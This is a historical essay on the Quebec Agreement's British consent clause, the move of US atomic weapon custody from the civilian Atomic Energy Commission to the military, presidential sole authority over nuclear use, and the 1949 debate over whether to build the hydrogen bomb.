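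The two leaders set up a Combined Policy Committee in Washington to manage the partnership. Stimson, Bush and Conant represented the United States, Field Marshal Sir John Dill and Colonel J. J. Llewellin represented Britain, and C. D. Howe, a government minister, represented Canada. The committee agreed on the programme of work, allocated scarce materials and settled questions about what the agreement meant. Scientists in the two countries were to exchange their research fully, but information about large plants could be shared only under special arrangements that the committee approved.

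Canada's prime minister, Mackenzie King, hosted the Quebec conference but did not sign the agreement. Howe's seat gave Canada a part in managerial decisions about the project. Britain also had a part in the most important political decision, whether to use the bomb.

In a written agreement made at Hyde Park in September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill said that they might, after "mature consideration", use the bomb on Japan, with a warning that more would follow until it surrendered. They also agreed to continue full collaboration after the war until both sides chose to end it. After Roosevelt's death, American officials had no authenticated copy of the agreement, according to a note in the State Department's edition, and Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy.

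### The meeting of 4 July 1945

On 30 April 1945 Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson, Dill's successor, told London that the Americans would soon need to know the British view on using the bomb. According to Hymans (2009), in *Britain and Hiroshima*, Churchill and Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, had a minor discussion about the proper form for consent. Churchill initialled the text on 1 July. (Ruane, in *Winston Churchill, the atomic bomb and the end of the war*, gives 2 July.)

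The committee met at the Pentagon on 4 July, with Stimson in the chair. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945), Wilson reported that his government agreed to the use of "the T. A. weapon against Japan" (T. A. stood for Tube Alloys, the British code name for the project), and the committee took note. Wilson did not limit the number of bombs, ask about targets or require a warning. His government's consent therefore covered both Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and would have covered any later bomb. Howe was present, but the minutes mention only British and American agreement.

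Historians disagree about why Britain consented so easily. The official historians John Ehrman and Margaret Gowing thought it was too weak to do more than approve what the Americans wanted. Bernstein and Sherwin argue that Churchill valued the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. Hymans objects that both accounts treat Britain as a single decision-maker, when Churchill had made sure hardly anyone could disagree with him. He refused to fully inform the Cabinet or even the Chiefs of Staff. When Anderson asked him in March 1944 to let more people into the secret, he wrote "What can they do about it?" in the margin.

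The few who did know had doubts. Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington, suggested to Stimson on his own initiative that the Japanese be given at least 48 hours' warning. Anderson was deeply concerned about using the bomb, and Lord Cherwell expected that, before using it, the Americans would propose some way to prevent an arms race. In a 1953 letter quoted in *The Nuclear Certificate*, Cherwell told Churchill he was fairly certain that Anderson, with Cherwell's support, had tried again in the spring of 1945 to bring the matter to the Cabinet.

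Hymans's argument is stronger than Ehrman's. The British Chiefs of Staff were silent because they did not know enough about the bomb to form an opinion, not because they were deferring to the Americans, as Ehrman thought.

Ruane calls the American request for consent more a courtesy than an obligation, and reports that Anderson's circle had found out that the Quebec Agreement did not bind Truman. Stimson still took the trouble to get British consent on the record, so a refusal would at least have been awkward for him. Churchill consented without asking for anything in return. Two weeks later, on 18 July at Potsdam, he urged Truman to consider the lives that insisting on unconditional surrender would cost, and to let the Japanese save some of their military honour. Truman replied that they had had none since Pearl Harbor. If Churchill had attached a condition about the peace terms to his consent,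 Truman might well have rejected it, but he would have had to consider the terms and the bomb together, as Ralph Bard and Szilard had wanted.

Britain's right was a very weak check in 1945, mainly because Churchill alone held it and he favoured using the bomb. Clement Attlee, who replaced him as Prime Minister on 26 July, had known "absolutely nothing" about the weapon. Attlee had been in office for eleven days when the United States bombed Hiroshima. The UK Government's *What's the context* (2015) describes him as content to issue the public statement that Churchill had prepared.

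### "Full and effective cooperation"

Some American officials wanted to end the partnership as soon as the war was over. In October 1945 Secretary of the Navy James Forrestal feared that the British would use the Combined Policy Committee to reopen the question of the bomb's future. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945), he was inclined to consider the committee defunct. Harrison pointed out that a chain of other committees depended on it, and the committee survived.

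Attlee and King came to Washington in November. On the 15th, Truman read out a public declaration by the three countries with congressional leaders present, according to the Truman Library's transcript. The next day the three men signed a private memorandum asking for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy and for the committee to continue. Groves and Anderson outlined a new agreement. According to the State Department's record of the committee's December meeting, Patterson said the new agreement would completely supersede the one made at Quebec. Canada, which had not signed in 1943, now had a place on the sub-committee drafting it.

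By February 1946 the drafters had replaced consent with "prior consultation". *The President and the Bomb* dates the weakening of Britain's right to this change, but the three governments never adopted the draft, so the consent clause formally remained in force. According to Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, the draft stalled when the American members asked whether the United Nations Charter would oblige them to register a new agreement with the UN, and how publicity would affect the UN's own talks on atomic energy. In April the British suggested recording the terms in the committee's minutes instead. The Americans, with Canadian support, replied that they would have to report that too.

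Attlee wanted American help with the plutonium reactors that Britain had decided to build. He argued that Britain had given up its own work during the war and was entitled to the results. Truman replied that "full and effective cooperation" covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it meant handing over plant designs. The Quebec text gave him some support, since it also treated large plants separately from research. But under the American draft of the new agreement, each country was to receive the information its own programme required, which is hard to reconcile with a limit to basic science.

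Attlee asked King to take his side, but King declined, according to *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman* (Acheson, 1946). The Canadian embassy wrote only that Canada had always given the Americans full information and that an American official was permanently stationed at its Chalk River plant. Acheson took the letter as a way of avoiding the question.

### What Congress knew in 1946

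McMahon's original bill had offered some exchange of scientific information with other countries, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. The final Act's rules on restricted data made no exception for wartime allies. The Act also banned any exchange of information on industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards were in place. Wikipedia's *Quebec Agreement* reports that British scientists still working in the United States lost access to papers they had written only days before.

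Congress knew that Britain and Canada had been partners in the project, but it did not learn of the Quebec Agreement until 1947 (International Churchill Society, 2013). A British member of Parliament later said that he had given some details of the agreement in the House of Commons on 30 October 1945 (Hansard, 1951). Byrnes, Patterson, Groves and Bush all knew the partnership's terms and dealt with Congress on atomic energy while it was writing the law. Groves was also one of the Combined Policy Committee's secretaries in December 1945. None of them told the legislators that the bill conflicted with promises Truman and Roosevelt had made.

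Telling Congress might not have changed the law, since few senators would have wanted an exception for foreigners after the Canadian spy arrests. But Congress would have had to decide openly whether to break a promise to an ally.

A small group of ministers decided in January 1947 that Britain would build its own bomb. People often blame the Act for this decision, and it did cause resentment, but Britain had announced its plutonium reactors months before the Act passed. The ministers also worried about American isolationism and their country's standing as a great power.

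Congress did leave room for an international agreement of another kind. In case one was reached, the 1946 Act said that any conflicting provision would give way to a later treaty approved by the Senate, or a later agreement approved by Congress. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, with a board of consultants led by Lilienthal, had proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. Wellerstein stresses that the plan relied on physical control of materials instead of secrecy, and would let countries use atomic energy peacefully but not make weapons. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June, adding that no great power should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The UN's own atomic energy commission approved the main principles that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union abstaining, but in May 1948 it voted to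 adjourn indefinitely, according to a chronology posted by the advocacy group ICAAD.

The Quebec Agreement could not benefit from that clause. It was older than the Act, and neither the Senate nor Congress had approved it.

### January 1948

The 1946 Act did not mention Britain's right to consent, but it created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which brought that right to an end. The committee learned of the Quebec Agreement on 12 May 1947. Senators Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper were very disturbed that Britain could forbid an American atomic attack, and pressed the administration to remove the clause.

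The administration also wanted uranium. Since July 1946 the United States and Britain had been dividing new ore equally. Britain had accumulated about 3,200 tons, far more than it could use, while the American programme was running short. Under Secretary of State Robert Lovett opened talks on 10 December 1947. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947) show that the Americans had brought the talks forward to keep the subject out of the congressional debate on European recovery aid, which Britain badly needed.

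The British negotiators arrived with instructions not to give up any of their uranium. Midway through the talks they went home to consult their superiors, and they came back ready to agree. The Quebec Agreement lapsed under the new arrangement, the *modus vivendi* of 7 January 1948. The United States got all the uranium from the Belgian Congo for two years and most of Britain's surplus. Britain got an exchange of information in nine areas, which Lovett (1948) described as "heavily loaded in our favor" in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*. The President also gave up his say over Britain's commercial use of atomic energy.

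Lovett told the Joint Committee that the arrangement did not need the Senate's approval because it took the form of a minute of the Combined Policy Committee. The Americans had rejected much the same approach when the British proposed it in April 1946. Donald Maclean, a British diplomat and Soviet spy, was one of the officials who signed the December minutes, so Moscow probably knew more about these talks than the British or American public did.

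The senators had a strong case against the consent clause. Roosevelt had given a foreign government a veto over American weapons without telling the Senate, and voters could not have held him to account for a secret promise. Congress had set up the Joint Committee to discover such commitments. But the committee's members answered only to Americans, and Britain had contributed its scientists and early research to the project in reliance on an agreement between the two governments. By making the programme more accountable at home, Congress took away Britain's say in how the weapon would be used.

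A treaty approved by the Senate would have been harder to discard, but a Senate debate in 1943 would have exposed the project. Churchill told the House of Commons in 1954 that the agreement had been too secret to reveal to Parliament, and that the question of ratification therefore "did not arise here or in the United States" (Hansard (1954)). Because of this secrecy, the clause had no public defenders in either country when the senators attacked it.

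### Truman's word

Later in 1948 the National Security Council drafted a policy that the United States should make no commitment denying it the right to use atomic weapons in a war, unless an acceptable system of international control was in place. On 30 November 1950, during the Korean War, Truman gave Britain reason to regret the loss of its veto when his answers at a press conference gave the impression that he was considering using the bomb in China. When Attlee came to Washington, Truman's advisers expected him to ask for consultation, and probably for a right of consent. They thought the British were strongly opposed to using the bomb in China, and recommended making no commitment that restricted American action.

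On 7 December, after a private talk with Attlee, Truman told the two delegations that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether to put this in writing. Truman said no, because a man's word "wasn't made any better by writing it down", according to Jessup (1950), in *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)*.

The next day Truman met his advisers in his office to settle the wording of the public statement. Lovett reminded him how strongly Vandenberg and Hickenlooper had objected to the old consent clause, and Gordon Arneson drafted two sentences to replace Truman's promise to consult Attlee before deciding whether to use the bomb. In them, Truman said he hoped he would never have to use it and wanted "to keep the Prime Minister at all times informed" of developments that might change the situation.

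American officials then asked the British to delete the original promise from their minutes of the meeting, saying that Truman had corrected himself. The British left it out of the copy they gave the Americans but kept it in their own files.

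## Who held the bombs, 1947 to the 1960s

Britain lost its veto in January 1948, but the American armed forces still could not have used an atomic bomb on their own, because the AEC had had custody of every atomic weapon in the country since 1 January 1947. The Manhattan District had handed over its stockpile in the last weeks of 1946. By January 1961 the armed forces held about nine-tenths of a far larger arsenal. Two presidents made this change in small steps, without a vote in Congress, using the clause in section 6 of the 1946 Act that let them order the AEC to deliver weapons to the armed forces.

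### A stockpile in pieces

In April 1947, Truman learned that none of the AEC's few bombs was assembled. The civilian assembly teams had broken up, and the soldiers who were to replace them were still in training. Wellerstein estimates in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (2012) that an atomic attack on the Soviet Union would have taken at least weeks to launch.

Some accounts say the country had seven bombs at this time, and others say thirteen. Seven is probably the number for which the AEC had all the parts, and thirteen the number for which it had enough fissionable material. According to Hewlett and Duncan, the AEC was dangerously short of certain critical parts. It was building a new plant to make one of them, the neutron initiator, which starts the chain reaction. Initiators contained polonium, which decays so quickly that the AEC had to keep making more. *History of the Custody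 and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), gives "about 13" as the number Lilienthal supplied to Truman. But the blank he was filling in was for the number of bombs with all their parts, which fits seven better.

Civilian custody also divided the chain of command. At Sandia Base in New Mexico, where the AEC prepared weapons, Army Colonel Gilbert Dorland was personally responsible for the weapon materials. He took orders about them from the AEC's General Manager, but his military superior reported to Groves, who now ran the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, the services' joint organisation for atomic weapons. In August 1947 Groves observed that the AEC's local manager could not really be responsible for the bombs unless he commanded the troops guarding them. His solution was to ask the President to give all the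 weapons to the services.

### How custody worked as a check

Civilian custody was a check on the military because it kept the AEC's atomic bombs apart from the Air Force's bombers, although Groves was right that the AEC could not have stopped soldiers from seizing the bombs by force. Before an attack, the President had to order the AEC to release the weapons. Military teams then had to collect the parts, assemble them and load them into aircraft. A general who wanted to start an atomic war without permission would first have had to take bombs from the AEC, and an officer who had merely misread an order would have been very unlikely to do that.

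The AEC could not refuse a presidential order to deliver a weapon. But the order would have alerted people outside the military chain of command, and carrying it out took time, during which the President might have changed his mind.

This delay was also the main objection to civilian custody. In June 1948 Lilienthal told Forrestal, by then the first Secretary of Defense, that in tests a message from the President reached Sandia within thirty minutes. Assembling and moving the bombs would have taken longer. One storage site had two assembly teams of 77 technically qualified men each, and the bombs they assembled would still have had to reach an airfield within range of the target.

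### The dispute of 1948

In November 1947 General Lewis Brereton, chairman of the Military Liaison Committee, told the AEC that the services needed "actual custody of the completed weapons" to be ready at all times. He had little support from the Army. Its Chief of Staff, General Dwight Eisenhower, thought the weapons should go to the services eventually but apparently preferred not to raise the subject. The Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and growing tension over Berlin made the matter more urgent, and by spring the service secretaries and the Joint Chiefs of Staff were pressing Forrestal to take it to Truman.

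The two sides met in New Mexico in the last week of May. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, presented the AEC's technical case. Tests in the Pacific that spring had made almost every component of the existing bombs obsolete, so the services, had they held the bombs, would have had to send many straight back for modification. Inspecting stored bombs also helped scientists find improvements. Bradbury argued that readiness in a crisis depended on good procedures for handing over the bombs, and that it made no difference whether the people looking after them were military or civilian.

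General Kenneth Nichols, Groves's successor at the Special Weapons Project, answered the next day. He said every weapon in a war plan had to be under a single military command, and that the men who would use the bombs needed experience handling, assembling and repairing them. In a memorandum he drafted afterwards, he warned that having two masters control one function would leave "room for failure to act on an essential matter".

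Nichols meant this as a criticism, but it also describes the advantage of divided custody. When the decision is whether to destroy a city, a government might sensibly accept some risk of failing to act in order to lower the risk of acting wrongly. The danger of delay was fairly low in 1948 because the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb. A delay could have weakened the American response to an invasion of Western Europe, but it would not have left the stockpile exposed to an atomic attack.

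The AEC's technical case was weaker than its political one. The General Advisory Committee concluded in June that the services could learn to look after the bombs in time, and suggested giving them part of the stockpile. By 1950 they were doing most of the work already. At the storage site with the two assembly teams, eleven AEC employees worked alongside about 500 military personnel. Bradbury's argument therefore justified a delay of perhaps two years, whereas Lilienthal was making an argument that would not expire. He feared that the services would treat the bomb as just another weapon. (He also wanted to protect his agency's territory, as Wellerstein gathers from his journals.)

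Donald Carpenter, the businessman who had replaced Brereton, hoped that Forrestal and the AEC would jointly recommend a transfer. Lilienthal refused on 18 June. Six days later Soviet forces cut the last land link between West Germany and West Berlin, and Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe, but the atomic bombs stayed in the United States. The crisis seemed to strengthen Forrestal's case, but Lilienthal had been talking to the White House. On 30 June Truman's adviser Clark Clifford told him that the President was determined to keep civilian custody. The budget director then told Lilienthal that he and George Marshall, now Secretary of State, also opposed military custody.

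The outcome was therefore fairly predictable when the two sides met in Truman's office on 21 July. Forrestal left the presentation to Carpenter, who read out a long memorandum while Truman squirmed in his chair. Lilienthal handed over a technical paper and spoke informally about civilian control. He wrote in his diary, quoted in The President and the Bomb, that Truman said the bomb was "used to wipe out women and children and unarmed people" and was not for military uses. Three years earlier, Truman had written in his journal that the first target would be "a purely military one".

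Truman told Forrestal two days later that he would not transfer the weapons, and announced the decision on 24 July. In his formal letter, which reached Forrestal in August, he cited public policy, the close connection between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing system and the general world situation. These reasons were blander than what he had said in his office, and the world situation could also have been used to argue for a transfer. Truman may have thought that giving the bombs to the services in the middle of the Berlin crisis would look like preparation for war. He also told Forrestal that he might reconsider after the autumn elections.

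Giving the bombs to Forrestal's department would not, strictly speaking, have ended civilian control. The National Security Act of 1947 had put a civilian secretary over the armed services and barred from the post anyone who had been a regular officer on active duty in the previous ten years. But Forrestal was responsible for preparing the services to fight. Truman was keeping the weapons with Lilienthal's Atomic Energy Commission, which had no such responsibility and no war plans of its own.

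### NSC-30

In May 1948 Kenneth Royall, who had helped write the May–Johnson bill and was now Secretary of the Army, asked for a study of who could authorise the use of atomic weapons. He wrote that the Joint Chiefs might do so on their own initiative, or that the decision might be reserved to the President or someone else. The State Department noted that the question had never officially come before it. Truman had ordered a halt to the atomic bombing of Japan in August 1945, but almost three years later nobody had made that order a general rule.

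The National Security Council answered Royall in September with a paper known as NSC-30. NSC-30 did not commit the United States in advance to using or not using atomic weapons in a war. It reserved the decision for the Chief Executive, who could make it "when he considers such decision to be required" and did not have to consult anyone.

NSC-30 was a statement of policy that a later President could replace. But in November 1950, during the Korean War, a White House press statement said that "by law, only the President can authorize the use of the atom bomb". *The President and the Bomb* points out that there was no such law.

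### Truman gives way

Truman's refusal lasted less than two years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, Lilienthal left the AEC early in 1950, and war broke out in Korea that June. Eleven days before the war, Truman let the services have 90 non-nuclear assemblies for training. These were bombs without their capsules, the removable pieces of fissionable material at the centre.

After the fighting started, the Joint Chiefs asked to store more assemblies in England. The AEC's new chairman, Gordon Dean, went with the Secretary of Defense to get Truman's approval. By the end of September there were also assemblies on Guam and on an aircraft carrier in the Mediterranean, while the capsules stayed in the United States with the AEC. In an emergency the services would have to fly out only the capsules, which were much easier to move than whole bombs. This compromise removed much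 of the delay but kept the civilian check, since an assembly could not produce an atomic explosion without its capsule.

In April 1951 Truman went further and approved the transfer of nine complete weapons to the Air Force. Nobody had consulted Dean, who somehow found out that the Joint Chiefs were asking for weapons and telephoned the White House. The transfer had not yet taken place when Truman saw him on the afternoon of 6 April, but Truman had already made up his mind. Dean came away with the impression that Truman would bring in the AEC and the State Department before any decision to use the weapons, though Truman apparently made no definite promise.

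The nine weapons went to Guam in late June. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force Chief of Staff and a nephew of the senator, had custody of them as Truman's personal representative. They were a small part of a stockpile of more than 400. But Dean saw the transfer as the end of the AEC's "civilian responsibility over a portion of our war reserve", according to an AEC paper that Belk, a White House aide, forwarded in 1961 (*Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*).

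The AEC was divided over defending its position, and at least one commissioner thought its custody was already "an empty concept". The AEC had even joined the Military Liaison Committee in proposing to give the services a capsule for every assembly they had deployed, but the Joint Chiefs had rejected this as "untimely". The Chiefs evidently cared more about having some complete weapons than about having all of them at once.

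The Joint Chiefs then tried to get a general rule. In written comments on their draft, Dean (1952) warned that parts of it might seem to conflict with the National Security Council's duty to advise the President on the use of atomic weapons. Wellerstein and Kelly (2018) report that the AEC found the draft unclear about how, when and where the services might use the bombs.

The version Truman approved on 10 September 1952, the "Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons", met this objection. Only the President could authorise the Secretary of Defense to use atomic weapons, on whatever conditions he chose, and custody alone did not give the services the right to use them. But the Department of Defense was to have custody of all the weapons overseas, and of as many at home as "operational flexibility and military readiness" might require, with no upper limit. Truman made little use of this permissive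 rule before leaving it to his successor, and never let the services have more than nine complete weapons.

### Eisenhower disperses the weapons

Early in Eisenhower's presidency, the acting secretaries of State and Defense recommended that he transfer all completed weapons to the Department of Defense, according to the National Security Council's *Memorandum for the President* (1953). The Department of Defense's *Statement by the Acting Secretary of Defense on Transfer of Custody* criticized an arrangement that split responsibility for storing, maintaining and guarding the stockpile between two agencies.

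Eisenhower moved more gradually than they wanted. On 20 June 1953 he let the services have capsules to match the assemblies they already held on ships and at bases where the United States did not need another government's permission. In December 1954 he approved a plan to spread weapons among bases at home and abroad. Lewis Strauss, who had succeeded Dean, suggested that the AEC keep legal custody of the dispersed weapons, but the AEC as a whole sided with the Secretary of Defense.

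Eisenhower made an exception in August 1955 for bombs of more than 600 kilotons, about forty times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The AEC kept custody of these even after they went to military bases, and it sent civilian custodians with them. Nobody could insert a capsule unless the custodian approved and was present.

The services found civilian custody of the capsules awkward. If a crew loaded a bomb before the President had released it, they had to unload it to put in the capsule. If they flew it away from a threatened base without the capsule, they had to land before they could attack. Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, also worried that the presence of a civilian on a warship, however well disguised, would reveal to an enemy what the ship was carrying. From June 1956 military officers could act as the AEC's custodians on ships and in transit, and by February 1957 they were doing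 so at all the dispersed sites. Eisenhower ended the arrangement in February 1959, which left the AEC with custody of only a central reserve.

An exercise in June 1955 had exposed serious delays in handing over weapons, so in April 1956 he agreed that the AEC would automatically release every finished weapon it still held if certain military commanders declared a defence emergency. He also gave advance authority to use nuclear weapons in the air defence of the United States. According to Wellerstein, further directives in 1957 let field commanders use them in some situations without asking him first. Historians call this *predelegation*.

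Predelegation weakened presidential control more than the transfer of custody did. The authority still legally came from Eisenhower, who had signed the directives, but an officer would have decided whether what he saw on radar was the situation Eisenhower had in mind. This was a partial return to the order of July 1945, under which attacks could go ahead without a new decision by the President. In 1960 the government tightened the other emergency rule, requiring the AEC to have an order from the Joint Chiefs or someone above them before releasing its remaining weapons.

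The table gives the size of the stockpile and the military's share. Government censors removed details of how the stockpile was divided between the AEC and the services from the Pentagon's history, so the shares come from other evidence. The figures up to 1959 are for the end of June.

| Year | Weapons in the stockpile | Complete weapons in military custody |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 | None |
| 1948 | 56 | None |
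| 1949 | 169 | None |
| 1951 | 438 | 9, or 2% |
| 1952 | 832 | 9, or 1% |
| 1955 | 2,280 | About 40% planned |
| 1959 | 12,305 | All except the central reserve |
| January 1961 | About 18,000 | About 90% |

The Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) says custody was finally settled in 1966–67. Since then the armed forces have held essentially all the country's finished nuclear weapons.

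### Did technology force the change?

Wellerstein explains the shift by the growing Soviet threat, by commissioners who fought less hard than Lilienthal, and by changes in the weapons themselves.

The Soviet threat was a good reason for moving bombs closer to aircraft. By 1955 American commanders planned to use most of their weapons in the first few days of a war, which left little time for deliveries from central depots. Those depots had also become targets. But the urgency came partly from American choices. Eisenhower's administration had decided to answer all but the most minor aggression with nuclear weapons, which it hoped would save money and manpower. Because this policy relied so heavily on nuclear weapons, the services naturally wanted large numbers of them close at hand, as Lilienthal had feared. In hearings in 1956 and 1957, General James Gavin told the Joint Committee on Atomic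 Energy that the Army needed 151,000 nuclear weapons. He estimated that a field army might use 423 in one day of intense combat.

The weakness of later commissioners explains less. Strauss gave way more easily than Lilienthal, and according to the paper Belk forwarded, the AEC made no concerted effort to defend civilian control after the spring of 1956. But Lilienthal won in 1948 because Truman already agreed with him. Eisenhower had believed since 1947 that the services should eventually have the weapons, so a more stubborn AEC would probably only have slowed him down.

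The technological argument is that engineers began to build "sealed-pit" weapons, with the fissionable material permanently inside. These had no removable capsule, so the AEC could not keep the fissionable material in one place while the services kept the rest of the bomb in another. Sealed weapons also suited air defence, where a crew might have only minutes to respond.

The dates suggest that this was not the main explanation. The nine weapons went to Guam in 1951, and Eisenhower approved large-scale dispersal in 1954. The plans of those years still counted capsules and assemblies separately, so in most cases the government could have kept them apart and decided not to. Wellerstein makes the related point that designers could have made separation easier if civilian custody had been the government's main concern.

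Many sealed warheads could not detonate without a small part called the arming plug, which could be kept separately. By 1960 the United States was storing weapons in Europe for its allies to use in a war, and American custodians held the plugs. AEC employees could presumably have held them instead. This would not have worked for weapons such as the Thor and Jupiter missiles, because removing a vital part would have made the launch too slow. The custodian instead controlled the launch itself with one of two keys. Technology made civilian custody impractical for the fastest weapons of the late 1950s, but by then the government had already given up most civilian custody.

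### Coded locks and one person's authority

The arrangements in Europe exposed another weakness of physical custody. Some allied aircraft stood ready to take off within fifteen minutes with American bombs attached, each under the control of an American custodian. The Department of Defense maintained that the United States still possessed these weapons, as the law required, because an ally would have had to use force to take one. Representative Chet Holifield, the acting chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, accepted this argument while an aircraft was on the ground but not once it had taken off. He led a group from the committee on a tour of European bases in late 1960. In its report, the group seriously doubted that the alert procedures were legal and recommended a "permissive action link" on every nuclear weapon in NATO Europe.

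A permissive action link is a lock that prevents a weapon from being armed until someone enters the correct code. In June 1962 President John Kennedy ordered these locks for the American weapons in Europe. They restored some of the separation that the AEC had once provided, because the people holding the bomb again lacked something they needed to set it off. A code can be sent much faster than a capsule, but it reaches the crew through the military chain of command, and no civilian agency has to release it. The locks protect against a rogue officer, an ally or a thief, but not against a mistaken order from the President.

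The President alone still has the authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. Later presidents narrowed Eisenhower's advance delegations but kept the rule in NSC-30. The President and the Bomb explains that nobody else's consent is necessary, although many people believe that the Secretary of Defense must agree before a nuclear attack. The site also notes that defenders of the rule now usually cite the President's constitutional position as commander in chief, an argument that became common only after Truman had established the practice. In the Soviet Union, by contrast, a committee, the Politburo, held this authority.

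Critics of the American system object that it could let a confused, misinformed or reckless President start a nuclear war. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly introduced a bill to forbid a President to use nuclear weapons first unless Congress has declared war. Defenders of sole authority usually argue that a President might have only minutes to respond to incoming missiles, too little time to get a second person's agreement. This is a serious argument when the United States is retaliating, but a much weaker one when it is striking first, because the President can then usually choose the time.

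## How far the Commission answered to the public

The scientists who campaigned against the May–Johnson bill in 1945 wanted people outside the atomic programme to be able to find out what it was doing and object. Congress put civilian commissioners in charge, but it also passed a secrecy law that made it hard for outsiders to object to anything specific.

### Lilienthal before the Senate

Truman appointed David Lilienthal chairman on 28 October 1946. The Senate's hearings on him and his colleagues opened on 27 January 1947, almost four weeks after he began running the AEC. The senators on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held hearings on 24 days. The committee's printed record, *Confirmation of Atomic energy commission and general manager* (1947), covers Lilienthal's career at the Tennessee Valley Authority, the handover from the Manhattan Project, and whether civil or military work should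 come first.

The last of these subjects mattered most, but most of the attention went to Senator Kenneth McKellar, a Tennessee Democrat who had quarrelled with Lilienthal for years over the Tennessee Valley Authority. McKellar did not belong to the committee, but Time reported that its Republican majority let him ask questions for three weeks. He used gossip and crank letters, and insisted on knowing where Lilienthal's elderly parents had been born. According to the Nuclear Museum, he insinuated that a man with Lilienthal's eastern European background must be tainted with Communism.

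The committee voted eight to one for Lilienthal. The dissenter, John Bricker of Ohio, then asked the full Senate to send the nomination back to committee, which would probably have killed it. Robert Taft, who chaired the Republicans' policy committee, had a more serious objection than McKellar's. According to Time, he called Lilienthal a "typical power-hungry bureaucrat" and one of a group of officials who had defied Congress. Arthur Vandenberg led the Republicans who disagreed with Taft. On the final vote, by Time's count, 20 Republicans voted with Vandenberg and 23 with their leaders.

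The Senate could have rejected Lilienthal and took ten weeks to decide, so this was real scrutiny. But the senators mostly examined his past, which, unlike the AEC's performance, they could debate openly. Six days before the vote, Truman had been shocked to learn how few bombs the country had, and no senator could have mentioned the number on the Senate floor.

### The advice against the "Super"

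After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, Edward Teller and some other physicists wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super. An ordinary fission bomb would heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused and released far more energy. Deuterium was cheap, and adding more would make a bigger explosion, limited only by what an aircraft or ship could carry.

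Bush and Conant warned Stimson about hydrogen bombs in 1944, and Oppenheimer described them to the Interim Committee in 1945. But according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman apparently didn't hear of them until October 1949, more than four years into his presidency.

The AEC asked its General Advisory Committee whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October 1949, with Oppenheimer in the chair; Glenn Seaborg was in Europe. They heard from the State Department, the AEC's intelligence staff and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, among others. The General Advisory Committee (1949) judged that a determined programme had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, though only a full test could show whether a design worked. It wrote that one bomb might have hundreds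 of times the force of an existing one and damage hundreds of square miles, so using it would carry "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further.

All eight opposed an all-out effort. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, thought the United States should never build the Super, because it "might become a weapon of genocide". They argued that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviet Union ever used a Super, the United States could retaliate effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted Truman to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought that existing instruments could probably detect a test that broke the pledge.

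These men accepted nuclear weapons. In the same report they recommended studying how to make more fissionable material and working harder on atomic weapons for the battlefield. Conant, Oppenheimer and Fermi had all supported using the bomb on Japan. Their military argument was good, since enough atomic bombs could already destroy any Soviet city. Their forecast was worse, because they thought it far from certain that the Soviet Union would have a Super within a decade, and it tested one in 1955.

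The Joint Chiefs complained that the scientists on the General Advisory Committee had exceeded their jurisdiction by advising on strategy, according to *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*. Strictly, they were right, because the 1946 Act limited the committee to scientific and technical questions. But the AEC had asked whether to build the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super, and nobody could answer that with physics alone. The committee also asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement explaining how much the Super could destroy and that it had no known peaceful use.

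### Three commissioners against two

The AEC normally decided on new types of weapon itself, after consulting the Defense Department. In *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), the commissioners told Truman that the consequences of this weapon were too great for the usual procedure and that "this decision is one for the President". They gave him the arguments on both sides. In 1945, by contrast, the people running the Manhattan Project had prepared an attack and treated the President's silence as approval.

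Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and the physicist Henry Smyth, who had written the official account of the wartime project, recommended against developing the Super at that time. Lilienthal thought Americans already put too much faith in atomic weapons as a cheap answer to their military problems. Smyth pointed out that a decision to wait would be easier to reverse than one to go ahead. He added that he was "keenly aware" of his lack of special competence in such questions.

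Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach the Soviet government secretly about international control and, if that failed and the Defense Department agreed, to build the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super. Dean argued that renouncing it could give the Soviet Union a monopoly and shake Western Europe's confidence. He thought the Soviet government might put off a war if it knew that a single American weapon could obliterate Moscow. His worry was reasonable, since nobody in Washington knew Soviet intentions, but he assumed that the threat of many atomic bombs would not have the same effect.

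All five commissioners wrote that public discussion was "inescapable", "necessary" and "desirable", and that it should start from facts stated by the President. They also agreed that general discussion would give away no secrets, because scientists already knew the principles well. Even Dean and Strauss wanted Truman to announce any decision to build the weapon.

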